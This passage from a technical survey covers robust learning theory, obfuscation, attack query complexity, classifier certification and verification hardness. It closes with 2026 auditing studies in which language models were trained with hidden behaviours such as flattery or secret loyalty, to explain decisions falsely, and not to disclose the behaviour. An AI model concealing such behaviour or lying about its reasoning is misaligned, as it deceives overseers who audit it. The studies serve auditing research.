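2. Draw t examples from these with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Call the robust ERM oracle on the resulting sample.
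4. Repeat these steps on the order of d* + log(1/δ) times, and output the majority vote of the concepts.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the vote's robust risk is at most on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/m. The dual VC dimension now affects only the number of oracle calls. These calls are also independent, so they can run in parallel, whereas each round of boosting depends on the previous one.

Hanneke and Shaeiri, working independently, published a variant in September that keeps each example with probability 1/2 instead of drawing with replacement. It gives the same rate in the realizable case and an optimal rate in the agnostic case, where Montasser's bound has extra logarithmic factors. Their agnostic learner computes the share of concepts that vote for label 1 and uses held-out examples to choose how large this share must be to predict 1, rather than always requiring a simple majority.

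If the best concept has robust risk R, the agnostic learner's risk exceeds R by at most on the order of

√(R(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m.

For R = 1%, d = 10, δ = 0.01 and m = 100,000, this is about 0.14 percentage points, ignoring constants. A bound that didn't take advantage of R being small would give 1.2 points.

These rates match those of ordinary learning only in the worst case over distributions. For a particular distribution, robust learning may still need many more examples. Schmidt and colleagues found in 2018 that a constant number of examples is enough to separate certain pairs of Gaussian clouds in n dimensions, but that separating them robustly takes at least √n/log n. This is consistent with the general bound, which allows about n examples because halfspaces in n dimensions have VC dimension of about n.

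### Testing the vote on a left-out example

Hanneke and Shaeiri prove the realizable case with a leave-one-out argument. Their learner runs robust ERM on each of the 2^m subsets of the sample and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. For each example in turn, we remove it, form the vote from the others, and check whether the attacker can defeat the vote on the removed example. Let q be the number of examples on which the attacker succeeds. A removed example is no different from a new one drawn from D, so the expected robust risk equals the expected value of q/m. They show that q is at most 60d for every sample.

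For each failure, we fix one altered input z on which the vote is wrong. At least half of the subsets that omit the example produce concepts that are wrong at z, and these make up at least a quarter of all subsets. Averaged over all subsets, the number of fixed inputs on which the concept is wrong is therefore at least q/4, out of q. For the average to be this high, at least 1/16 of the subsets must produce a concept that is wrong on at least q/5 of the fixed inputs.

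But a robust ERM is never wrong on an altered version of an example it was trained on. If a concept is wrong on a particular set of q/5 fixed inputs, its subset must omit all the corresponding examples, and at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets do. The same limit applies to every pattern of errors with at least q/5 errors. A class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns on q inputs when q ≥ d, so

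1/16 ≤ (eq/d)^d · 2^(−q/5).

For d = 10 and q = 600, there are at most about 10^22 patterns, and each comes from at most a fraction 10^(−36) of the subsets. Together the patterns account for at most about 10^(−14) of the subsets, which contradicts the requirement of at least 1/16. The gap widens as q grows, so q must be below 600. The expected robust risk is therefore at most 600/m, which is 5% with 12,000 examples.

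The calculation does not depend on the number of alterations available to the attacker, because the proof fixes one altered input per example and counts the concepts that misclassify it. This would not work for a single robust ERM, since the attacker can choose a different alteration for each concept. In the class with the flaws, every concept is easy to attack, but each alteration defeats at most one concept.

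Two steps turn this into a practical guarantee. First, combining votes from different-length initial segments of the sample gives a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, not just on average. Second, a random selection of subsets replaces all 2^m subsets.

Some classes allow a proper version of the method. Hanneke and Shaeiri replace the vote with a class member that agrees with the majority wherever fewer than 1/k of the voters dissent. If k is the smallest number for which such a member always exists, on the order of (k · d · log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough. The combined class from 2019 has no finite k, because the majority vote of many members can have no flaws near inputs where every member has some.

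### Three voters or two thousand

Ordinary learning requires far fewer voters. *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) studied a learner that splits its sample into three parts, calls an ordinary ERM oracle on each, and takes the majority vote. The paper showed that this learner's expected error is optimal, which a single ERM cannot guarantee. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proved the corresponding bound with probability 1 − δ. The constant in the proof is ten million, so the guarantee requires about three billion examples for d = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, but its dependence on d, ε and δ is the best possible.

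Three voters are enough because the vote is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong, and a random input rarely falls where two independently trained classifiers are both wrong. But an attacker needs only one such point in the input's perturbation set.

The same difference explains why d* appears in the robust algorithm. At any one input, a few dozen randomly chosen voters will usually reproduce a clear majority. But the attacker can look for an input where the chosen voters are unrepresentative, so their vote must be close to the full vote on all inputs at once. On the order of d* voters are enough to ensure this, by the usual sampling bounds with the roles of inputs and concepts swapped.

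Montasser proved that, in general, the number of calls cannot be smaller. For every d and every sample size, there is a family of classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 where any learner that makes fewer than d* robust ERM calls fails on some class. On that class, its robust risk is above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, although a concept with robust risk 0 exists. For d = 10, a learner can fail after 2,046 calls, while on the order of 2,047 are enough.

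This limit is on the number of oracle calls, not on the number of examples or computing time. The learner does not know which class in the family it faces and can find out only by calling the oracle. If it knew the class, it could compute the robust ERMs without the oracle.

### What the oracle leaves hidden

In Montasser's construction, each input that the attacker can use has a default label. All concepts give the input this label except for a few, called its exceptional concepts. An input has at most 2^d − 1 of them, which is 1 for d = 1 and 1,023 for d = 10. Each example from D is generated from a random label y and a random set A that contains nearly all concepts but never the target. The attacker may use any input whose default label is y and whose exceptional concepts are all in A. The target returns y on all these inputs and so has robust risk 0, while every concept in A is wrong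 on at least one of them.

The learner would succeed if the oracle returned the target, but the probability that the target is among the concepts returned is below 1 in 1,000. A great many concepts in the class fit the sample perfectly, and nothing in the sample distinguishes the target from the others. This argument requires a very large class. For d = 10 and 100 examples, the proof uses about 10^637 concepts.

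An improper learner might still combine the returned concepts into something better, as the vote of three did for the class with the flaws. The second part of the proof rules this out. Take d = 1, so that d* = 3, and suppose two calls have returned the concepts f₁ and f₂. Consider an input u with default label 1 and exceptional concept f₁, and an input v with default label 0 and exceptional concept f₂:

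| Concept | Label of u | Label of v |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ | 1 | 1 |
| every other concept, including the target | 1 | 0 |

Both returned concepts give u and v the same label, so any combination of them does too, although the target labels the two inputs differently. For d = 10, the same construction works for up to 2,046 returned concepts, half of which are the exceptional concepts of u and half those of v.

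The learner must also be unable to recognise u and v from the training data. Montasser therefore builds the input space from many blocks, each containing the same collection of inputs in its own random order. A test example almost always comes from a block the learner has not seen. The learner may be able to locate the pair in this block, but it cannot tell which of the two is u. The oracle's choice of concepts could hint at the order, but a limited number of calls can reveal very little about most blocks.

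The attacker can use u if the test label is 1 and v if it is 0. The label and the order of the pair give four almost equally likely combinations, and the learner is wrong in two of them whatever labels it assigns to the two inputs. Its expected robust risk is therefore above 0.49.

With 2,047 different concepts, the learner would avoid this problem. At most 1,023 of them are exceptional for any one input, so their majority vote always returns the default label and has robust risk 0.

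Many familiar classes have a smaller dual VC dimension. Montasser notes that d* equals d for halfspaces and is polynomial in d for feed-forward networks of threshold units. The number of training runs is then modest, provided each run finds a robust ERM. Adversarial training of a neural network only approximates one, so the theorem does not guarantee that a vote of adversarially trained networks will be robust. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether such votes reduce robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training improves results on the training set but worsens them on new attacks.

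### Learning from attacks alone

If the learner has only a perfect attack oracle, it can replace each robust ERM call with the online procedure described earlier. In 2021, Montasser and colleagues combined this idea with the 2019 boosting algorithm. The number of examples no longer depended on L, but the number of attack calls was L times an exponential in d² · d*². Montasser reduced the exponential to a polynomial in d and d* by replacing boosting with bagging.

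The table below compares these learners for d = d* = 10, L = 100,000 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last row assumes d* robust ERMs, each using m · L attack calls.

| Method | Examples | Attack calls |
|---|---|---|
| One online learner | 2 million | 2 million |
| Boosting (2021) | 20,000 | 10^3,015 |
| Bagging (2026) | 200 | 200 million |

Bagging therefore makes more attack calls than a single online learner but needs far fewer examples. This is a good tradeoff when labelled data are scarce and attacks take little compute.

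The factor L cannot be removed entirely. Suppose the class consists of thresholds on a line, and D produces only two inputs, a left one with label 0 and a right one with label 1. The attacker can move the left input to any point below some position a, and the right input to any point from a upwards, so only the threshold at a is robust. Even if the learner is given D exactly, it must find a by submitting thresholds to the oracle, and each answer may reveal only which side of the submitted threshold a lies on. For a class of n thresholds, Montasser and colleagues prove that a learner can need at least ½ log₂(n − 1) calls, which is about ten for a million thresholds. The Littlestone dimension L of this class is about log₂ n, so the bound grows in proportion to L.

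For thresholds at arbitrary real numbers, L is infinite and no fixed number of attack calls is enough, however many examples the learner has. But if the learner knows the perturbation sets and can compute robust ERMs, a few examples are enough, because the VC dimension is 1. Montasser and colleagues conclude that, with a perfect attack oracle, a class is robustly learnable for all perturbation sets if and only if L is finite. Their general lower bound is only on the order of log log L, which leaves a wide gap for other classes.

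Because practical attacks can miss alterations, Montasser and colleagues also consider a deployed classifier that faces a real attacker. If an optimal online learner sees each successful attack, finds out the true label and updates its classifier, at most L attacks succeed in total, however the attacker behaves.

If the learner cannot change its classifier after training, it can train against an imperfect attacker instead. On the order of L examples and calls to the attacker are enough to ensure that this attacker rarely succeeds on new inputs. This count omits logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε and δ. The guarantee assumes that the attacker does not change its method after training.

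## Query access compared with access to a model's internals

When the target is a program or a trained network, a learner may be able to read its code or weights instead of querying it. A learner with the code can run it to answer any query. How much more they can learn from the code depends on the task and on how the program is written.

Someone who has the program of a pseudorandom function can copy it and predict every label, while an efficient learner that can only query the function does hardly better than a coin toss on new inputs. The same gap appears in the robust learning task with a clue that the attacker can erase. There, the target's own program is a robust classifier, and no efficient learner limited to queries can match it.

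### A secret in every version of the program

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it computes the same function but is unintelligible. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) restates the strictest standard, virtual black-box obfuscation, which requires that whatever an adversary can learn from the rewritten program, a simulator could also learn from queries alone. Barak and co-authors proved in 2001 that no method can meet this standard for all programs. They built functions with a secret that anyone can learn from any program that computes them, however it is written, but that no one can feasibly learn from queries alone.

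The idea is to feed the program to itself. Choose two random n-bit strings, α and β, and define two functions:

- C(x) returns β if x = α, and a string of zeros otherwise.
- D(P) takes a program P as its input, runs it on α for a limited time, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Suppose someone may have replaced C with a function that always returns zeros, and the secret is whether they did. Anyone with the programs for C and D can find out by running D on C's program. D returns 1 if C is genuine and 0 if it is not. This works however C is written, because D's output depends only on what its input program does.

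A querier doesn't have a program for C, so it can't submit one to D. To query C at α, it would have to guess α. It could also write its own program and submit that to D, but a program written without knowledge of the secret strings returns β on α with probability 2^(−n). For n = 128, a million queries succeed with probability about 10^(−32).

An extra input bit that selects C or D combines the two functions into one. Circuits need another step because a circuit that contains D is too large to be an input to D. Barak and co-authors therefore have the function output an encrypted copy of α and perform single logic operations on encrypted bits, so that someone with the circuit can run C on the encrypted α one gate at a time. This version assumes that one-way functions exist.

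These functions are contrived, but later results cover more natural ones. In *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) proved that no pseudorandom function family has a virtual black-box obfuscator that is secure against adversaries with some side information. The proof assumes that a weaker kind of obfuscator exists for all circuits, one that only has to hide which of two equivalent programs of the same size it started from.

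For password functions, by contrast, cryptographers have built obfuscators that work. A login program can store a scrambled version of the password, scramble whatever the user types, and compare the two. Someone who reads this program has no feasible way to find the password if it was chosen at random. If the programmer had instead written the password into the code, a reader would see it at once. Both programs compute the same function, so the value of having the code depends on how the program was written.

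Code can also be of little help when a solution is guaranteed to exist. Every graph on 2^n points contains n/2 points that are either all linked to each other or all unlinked. A searcher with a full list of links can easily find such a group by picking a point, keeping either the points linked to it or the points not linked to it, whichever set is larger, and repeating the process within that set. For n = 40, this means examining about two trillion links to find a group of 20. *White Box vs Black Box Complexity of Search Problems* shows that if the searcher instead has a short program that computes whether any two points are linked, the search remains infeasible, provided that collision-resistant hash functions exist. These are functions for which no fast algorithm can find two inputs with the same output.

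### Fragments of a program

*Restriction Access* (Dvir, Rao and colleagues, 2011) defines a form of access between queries and full code. For each sample, the oracle draws a random input x and leaves each variable unset, or "live", with probability µ. It fixes the other variables to their values in x, simplifies the target's program, and gives the learner the result. When µ = 0, the program reduces to the label of x, so the learner has an ordinary random example, and when µ = 1, the learner receives the entire program.

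Suppose the target is a decision tree that tests x₁, then returns x₂ if x₁ = 0 and x₃ if x₁ = 1. If the input is 101 and the first two variables are live, the learner receives a tree that tests x₁, then returns x₂ if x₁ = 0 and the constant 1 if x₁ = 1. If only the last two variables are live, the learner receives a tree that just returns x₃, because x₁ is fixed at 1 and the branch for x₁ = 0 is unreachable.

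Such fragments are enough to learn decision trees efficiently for every µ > 0 and every distribution. The variable at the root appears at the top of the fragment whenever it is live. If another variable is live in the same sample, which happens with probability µ², it can't be at the top, so the learner can rule it out as the root. With µ = 0.1 and 1,000 variables, about 1,150 samples are enough to identify the root with 99% confidence. The learner repeats this for each branch, using only the samples whose inputs follow that branch. It abandons any branch reached by less than a fraction ε/k of inputs, where k is the number of nodes in the tree, so the abandoned branches cause a total error of at most ε. If the learner can choose which variables are live, fragments with just two live variables are enough to reconstruct the whole tree exactly.

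The learner's tree is no larger than the target tree. This does not contradict Koch, Strassle and Tan's NP-hardness result, which holds even with a complete description of the function. The description in their proof is a list of links in a network, and it is hard to compute a small tree from that list. Restriction access gives the learner pieces of the small tree itself.

DNF formulas are harder to learn. Fixing variables removes every term that becomes false and shortens the others. If µ = 1/2 and the formula has not already become true, a term with five literals survives whole in one sample in 32. The learner can therefore collect short terms directly, but it sees only parts of long terms and must reconstruct them from many incomplete copies.

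Dvir and colleagues call this problem population recovery. Moitra and Saks (2013) illustrate it in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Lossy Population Recovery* with a palaeontologist who finds a few teeth of one dinosaur and a tailbone of another, and wants to describe every species and how common it was. In the formal version, the population consists of bit strings, and each bit of a sampled string is visible with probability µ.

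If µ = 1/2, the learner can find how common the all-zeros string is by taking an average. It counts the visible 1s in each sample and scores the sample +1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd. A string that contains any 1s gives even and odd counts equally often, so its scores average to 0. The all-zeros string always scores +1, so the average score over all samples equals its share of the population. To find the share of any other string, the learner first flips the visible bits in the positions where that string has a 1.

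If µ = 1/4, the corresponding score for j visible 1s is (−3)^j, which is about 3.5 billion for j = 20. A few samples with huge scores then dominate the average. Dvir and colleagues found better scores for µ above 0.365, and Moitra and Saks proved that good scores exist for every µ > 0. DNF formulas are therefore learnable from fragments in polynomial time for each fixed µ, but the exponent of n/ε in the bound rises from about 5.5 at µ = 0.5 to about 60 at µ = 0.1, ignoring constants.

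The signature theorem shows that label queries do not make DNF formulas easy to learn under the assumptions that make them hard to learn from random examples. But random fragments make them easy to learn, even though the learner has no control over which fragments it gets.

Oded Goldreich, commenting on *Restriction Access*, proposed a variant in which the learner receives some program for the restricted function, but not necessarily a piece of the original program. Learning in this variant is easy if each restriction fixes only a few variables. If the learner can choose to fix the same ten variables each time, it can combine 1,024 programs, one for each setting, into a program for the whole function. With random restrictions on 1,000 variables, it needs about a million programs. It is much less clear what a learner could do when restrictions fix more variables.

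### How many queries an attacker needs

An attacker with a classifier's weights can look for its errors directly, while one with only query access has to infer where they are. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, asked how many queries an attacker needs to make up for not having the weights. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the true labels, the distribution of inputs and the learning algorithm, but not the training sample. It makes q queries to the classifier and then commits to a rule for altering every possible input. The query complexity is the smallest q for which, with probability 99% over training samples, the rule achieves at least half the robust risk that an attacker with full knowledge could achieve.

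Their lower bound comes from counting. Each query has two possible answers, so q queries lead to at most 2^q different rules. Let s be the largest probability, over training samples, that any one rule succeeds. If the attacker may fail with probability κ, then 2^q · s must be at least 1 − κ, so

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s).

If no single rule works against more than one in a million of the classifiers that training could produce, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. The largest share that one rule works against is small when training can produce many different decision boundaries, so Głuch and Urbanke describe the bound in terms of the boundaries' entropy.

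The first example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The inputs lie on two parallel line segments of length m, one for each label, and the training sample has 2m points. The decision boundary zigzags between the segments, and its shape at any place depends only on the few training points nearby. Knowing the shape in one place gives an attacker almost no information about distant places, so the attacker needs on the order of m queries. This bound applies to an attacker that must come within a small constant fraction of the best possible attack, which is stricter than achieving half of it.

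A straight-line classifier on the same data is much easier to map. The attacker finds two points on the line by binary search, using ten queries per point to locate each to within a thousandth of the search interval. The number of queries doesn't grow with m.

In the second example, the inputs lie on two concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A network whose neurons square their inputs learns an ellipsoid as its decision boundary. In earlier experiments by Gilmer and colleagues with d = 500, such a network had an estimated error of 10^(−20), yet an attacker who moved inputs by about 0.18 could make it misclassify half of them. The attacker must know the directions in which the ellipsoid comes too close to a sphere. All directions are equally likely, because rotating the spheres does not change the distribution of the data.

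Głuch and Urbanke prove a lower bound of order d queries for a simplified version in which the errors form a single cap in a random direction. They conjecture that the real network is no easier to attack. They expect about d² queries to be enough, because describing an ellipsoid takes on the order of d² numbers. For d = 500, the number of queries needed would be between about 500 and 250,000, ignoring constants.

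Greater accuracy can also increase the number of queries an attacker needs. Suppose that, over random training samples, no input within the attacker's reach is misclassified with probability much above the average error δ. Any fixed attack rule then finds an error with probability of about δ, so it rarely achieves a large robust risk η. The attacker needs at least about log₂(η/(3δ)) queries. With η = 1/2 and δ = 10^(−20), that is about 64 queries.

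An attacker can easily make 64 queries and may even be able to make 250,000. The bounds also apply only if the attacker stops querying before it receives the inputs it has to alter. They do not cover an attacker that can test altered versions of a particular input. For shallow ReLU networks whose weights are in general position, an attacker that makes enough queries can even recover the weights, and it then has no disadvantage compared with an attacker that was given them.

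### Certifying a classifier from outside

A buyer who cannot see inside a classifier may want to check its robustness before using it. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies a certifier that has random examples from the buyer's data and may query the classifier at any input. It must estimate the constant-in-the-ball robust risk to within ε. Ordinary error is easy to estimate, with one query per example. For robust risk, the certifier must also determine whether the classifier's output changes anywhere in each example's perturbation set.

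Whether this is possible can depend on the shape of that set. Suppose the classifier is a halfspace in the plane, so its boundary is a straight line. If the sizes of the attacker's two coordinate changes can total at most 1, the perturbation set is a diamond. A line that separates any part of the diamond from its centre also separates at least one corner from the centre. Five queries, at the centre and the four corners, therefore show whether any allowed change alters an example's label. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the certifier needs 1,060 examples and 5,300 queries.

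If the attacker can instead move inputs by a straight-line distance of up to 1, the perturbation set is a disc, and no fixed number of queries is enough. The line may cut a thin sliver off the disc or pass just outside it, and both can remain possible after any finite number of answers. If all the buyer's inputs are at the centre of the disc, the robust risk is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

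Ashtiani and colleagues therefore allow some tolerance. The certifier's estimate may lie anywhere between the robust risk for a budget of 1 and that for a budget of 1 + γ, with an additional error of up to ε either way. A regular polygon that fits between the circles with these two radii can then replace the disc. For γ = 0.01, the polygon needs 23 corners, and the total rises to about 25,000 queries.

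Tolerance doesn't help with password functions, which return 1 at a single secret point in the plane and 0 elsewhere. The certifier can never tell whether that point is inside the disc or far away. The class of these functions has VC dimension 1, so a class that is simple to learn can still be impossible to certify.

Even for halfspaces, querying every corner of the perturbation set can become impractical in high dimensions. In d dimensions, the counterpart of the diamond has 2d corners, but if the attacker can change every coordinate by up to ρ, as is common for images, the perturbation set is a cube with 2^d corners. For d = 20, a certifier that checks every corner would need about a million queries per example.

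Ashtiani and colleagues also showed how a learner can use an attacker's queries. Suppose the attacker can find every vulnerable example with a constant number of queries per example, all within the perturbation sets. The learner can then add the queried points to its sample and treat robust learning as ordinary learning on the larger sample. If the class has a proper compression scheme, which can reconstruct a suitable member of the class from a few stored examples, the number of examples needed is of order t · log² t, where t is the VC dimension divided by ε². Montasser's 2026 bound is lower and applies to every class of finite VC dimension, but its learner is improper.

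Conversely, if robust learning takes many more examples than this, vulnerable inputs must be hard to find by queries. Both difficulties occur in the class whose concepts all have flaws, where proper learners fail. An attacker who doesn't know which of these concepts is the target must search an enormous perturbation set to find a flaw.

### The weights are not enough

Certifying that a halfspace is robust at a point takes one division if its weights are known, but no fixed number of queries is enough without them. For example, the boundary 3x + 4y = 5.05 is 5.05/5 = 1.01 from the origin, so an attacker who starts at the origin and can move a distance of at most 1 cannot cross it.

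The weights of a ReLU network determine whether an attack can succeed, but a certifier may take too long to work this out from them because the problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues proved its hardness in 2017 by encoding a satisfiability problem in the network, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) recounts.

A simple version of the encoding uses one input between 0 and 1 for each variable of a CNF formula with three literals per clause. For the clause x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃, a neuron computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃). When the inputs are bits, this is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To rule out fractions, the network adds xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) for each variable, which is 0 when xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The sum of all these terms is 0 exactly when the inputs are bits that satisfy the formula.

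The classifier returns 1 if the sum is 0 and 0 otherwise. The attacker starts from the input with every coordinate equal to 1/2 and can change each coordinate by up to 1/2. The attacker can change the classifier's output if and only if the formula is satisfiable. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can decide for every formula whether the classifier is robust at this input, even with full access to the weights, which are nearly all 1, −1 or 2.

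The problem remains hard even when the network's shape is restricted. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a closely related question, whether the output ever reaches 0, is NP-complete even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons in each layer. Depth can make such narrow networks very complicated. Two neurons can compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and applying it 20 times in a row produces about a million linear pieces. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that even approximating the largest output of certain narrow networks to within a fixed error is NP-hard. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) extends the difficulty to networks with random noise in their weights, so the hard cases are not limited to precisely chosen weights.

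Verification programs deal with this in two ways. A complete verifier always reaches the right answer given enough time. It splits the problem according to whether each neuron is active, because the network is linear once these choices are all fixed. With 50 undecided neurons there may be 2^50 cases, or about 10^15. An incomplete verifier quickly computes a bound on how far the output can move. If the output is 5 and the bound shows that no allowed alteration can lower it by more than 3, the output stays positive and the classifier is robust at that input. If the bound is 6, the result is inconclusive.

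Incomplete verifiers still have an advantage over queriers. If the verifier's bound is tight enough, it proves that the network's prediction is the same at every point in the perturbation set. A querier with no information about the network's structure cannot get this guarantee from a sample of points, because the prediction might differ at a point outside the sample.

### Auditors with and without internals

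People who audit AI models also have to decide how to divide their effort between querying a model and examining its internals. Several 2026 studies compared the two by planting a known rule or behaviour in a language model and testing whether an automated auditor could find it.

For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 versions of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions about cases described by ten fields. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used between one and four of the fields. One third also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, one third learned to explain them falsely, and the rest were not trained to explain them. An auditor saw a model's decisions on ten random cases, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool for the same cases, and had to predict its decisions on new cases.

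When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them for an explanation worked at least as well as any tool that used internals. Otherwise, tools that measure how strongly each field influences the output raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Reading predictions off intermediate layers, breaking activations down into interpretable features, and tracing circuits gave no reliable benefit. According to Zhong and colleagues' analysis, these methods mainly detected which field the model was reading and its value, rather than whether the field mattered to the decision.

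Zhong and colleagues also prove that if an ideal auditor already has the transcript and any explanation, a tool can raise its accuracy by at most √(I/2). Here I is the additional information, in nats, that the tool's output gives about the label. A gain of five percentage points therefore requires at least 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the information in a fair coin toss. The bound does not account for computing time, so it cannot show whether a real auditor could use what the tool provides.

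Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested a more open-ended search. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained each version not to disclose its behaviour. An auditing agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation, which succeeded if any guess was right.

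With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tools had a second model write many varied prompts and used no internals. Three versions of this approach succeeded in 52% to 58% of investigations. Tools that used internals helped only in some groups of models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group, but it stayed at about 34% in another. One tool, which altered the model's activations to make it more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

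An ideal auditor could never do worse with an extra tool, because it could ignore the output. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent sometimes underused a tool, failed to separate useful evidence from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a correct guess. A tool's benefit can also depend on what the auditor is looking for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical tasks. All three tools that used internals helped to uncover racial bias, but one made age bias harder to find.

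The theorems apply to these experiments only in part. With four of ten fields in use, *Pando*'s trees can encode roughly seven million different rules, but ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024. No auditor can therefore reliably identify such a rule from ten labels alone, however long it computes. But the rules are small decision trees, not pseudorandom functions, and an auditor free to choose its inputs could recover one with a moderate number of queries. Access to internals can save queries here, but an auditor could also find the rule without it.

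In *AuditBench*, many of the behaviours show up in ordinary conversation, so finding them does not require guessing a password. An auditor with the weights also has enough information, because the weights determine everything the model does. The low success rates reflect the limits of current tools and of the agent using them. NP-hardness does not explain those rates, because it concerns the worst case over all networks and does not determine how well better tools could work on the models people train.
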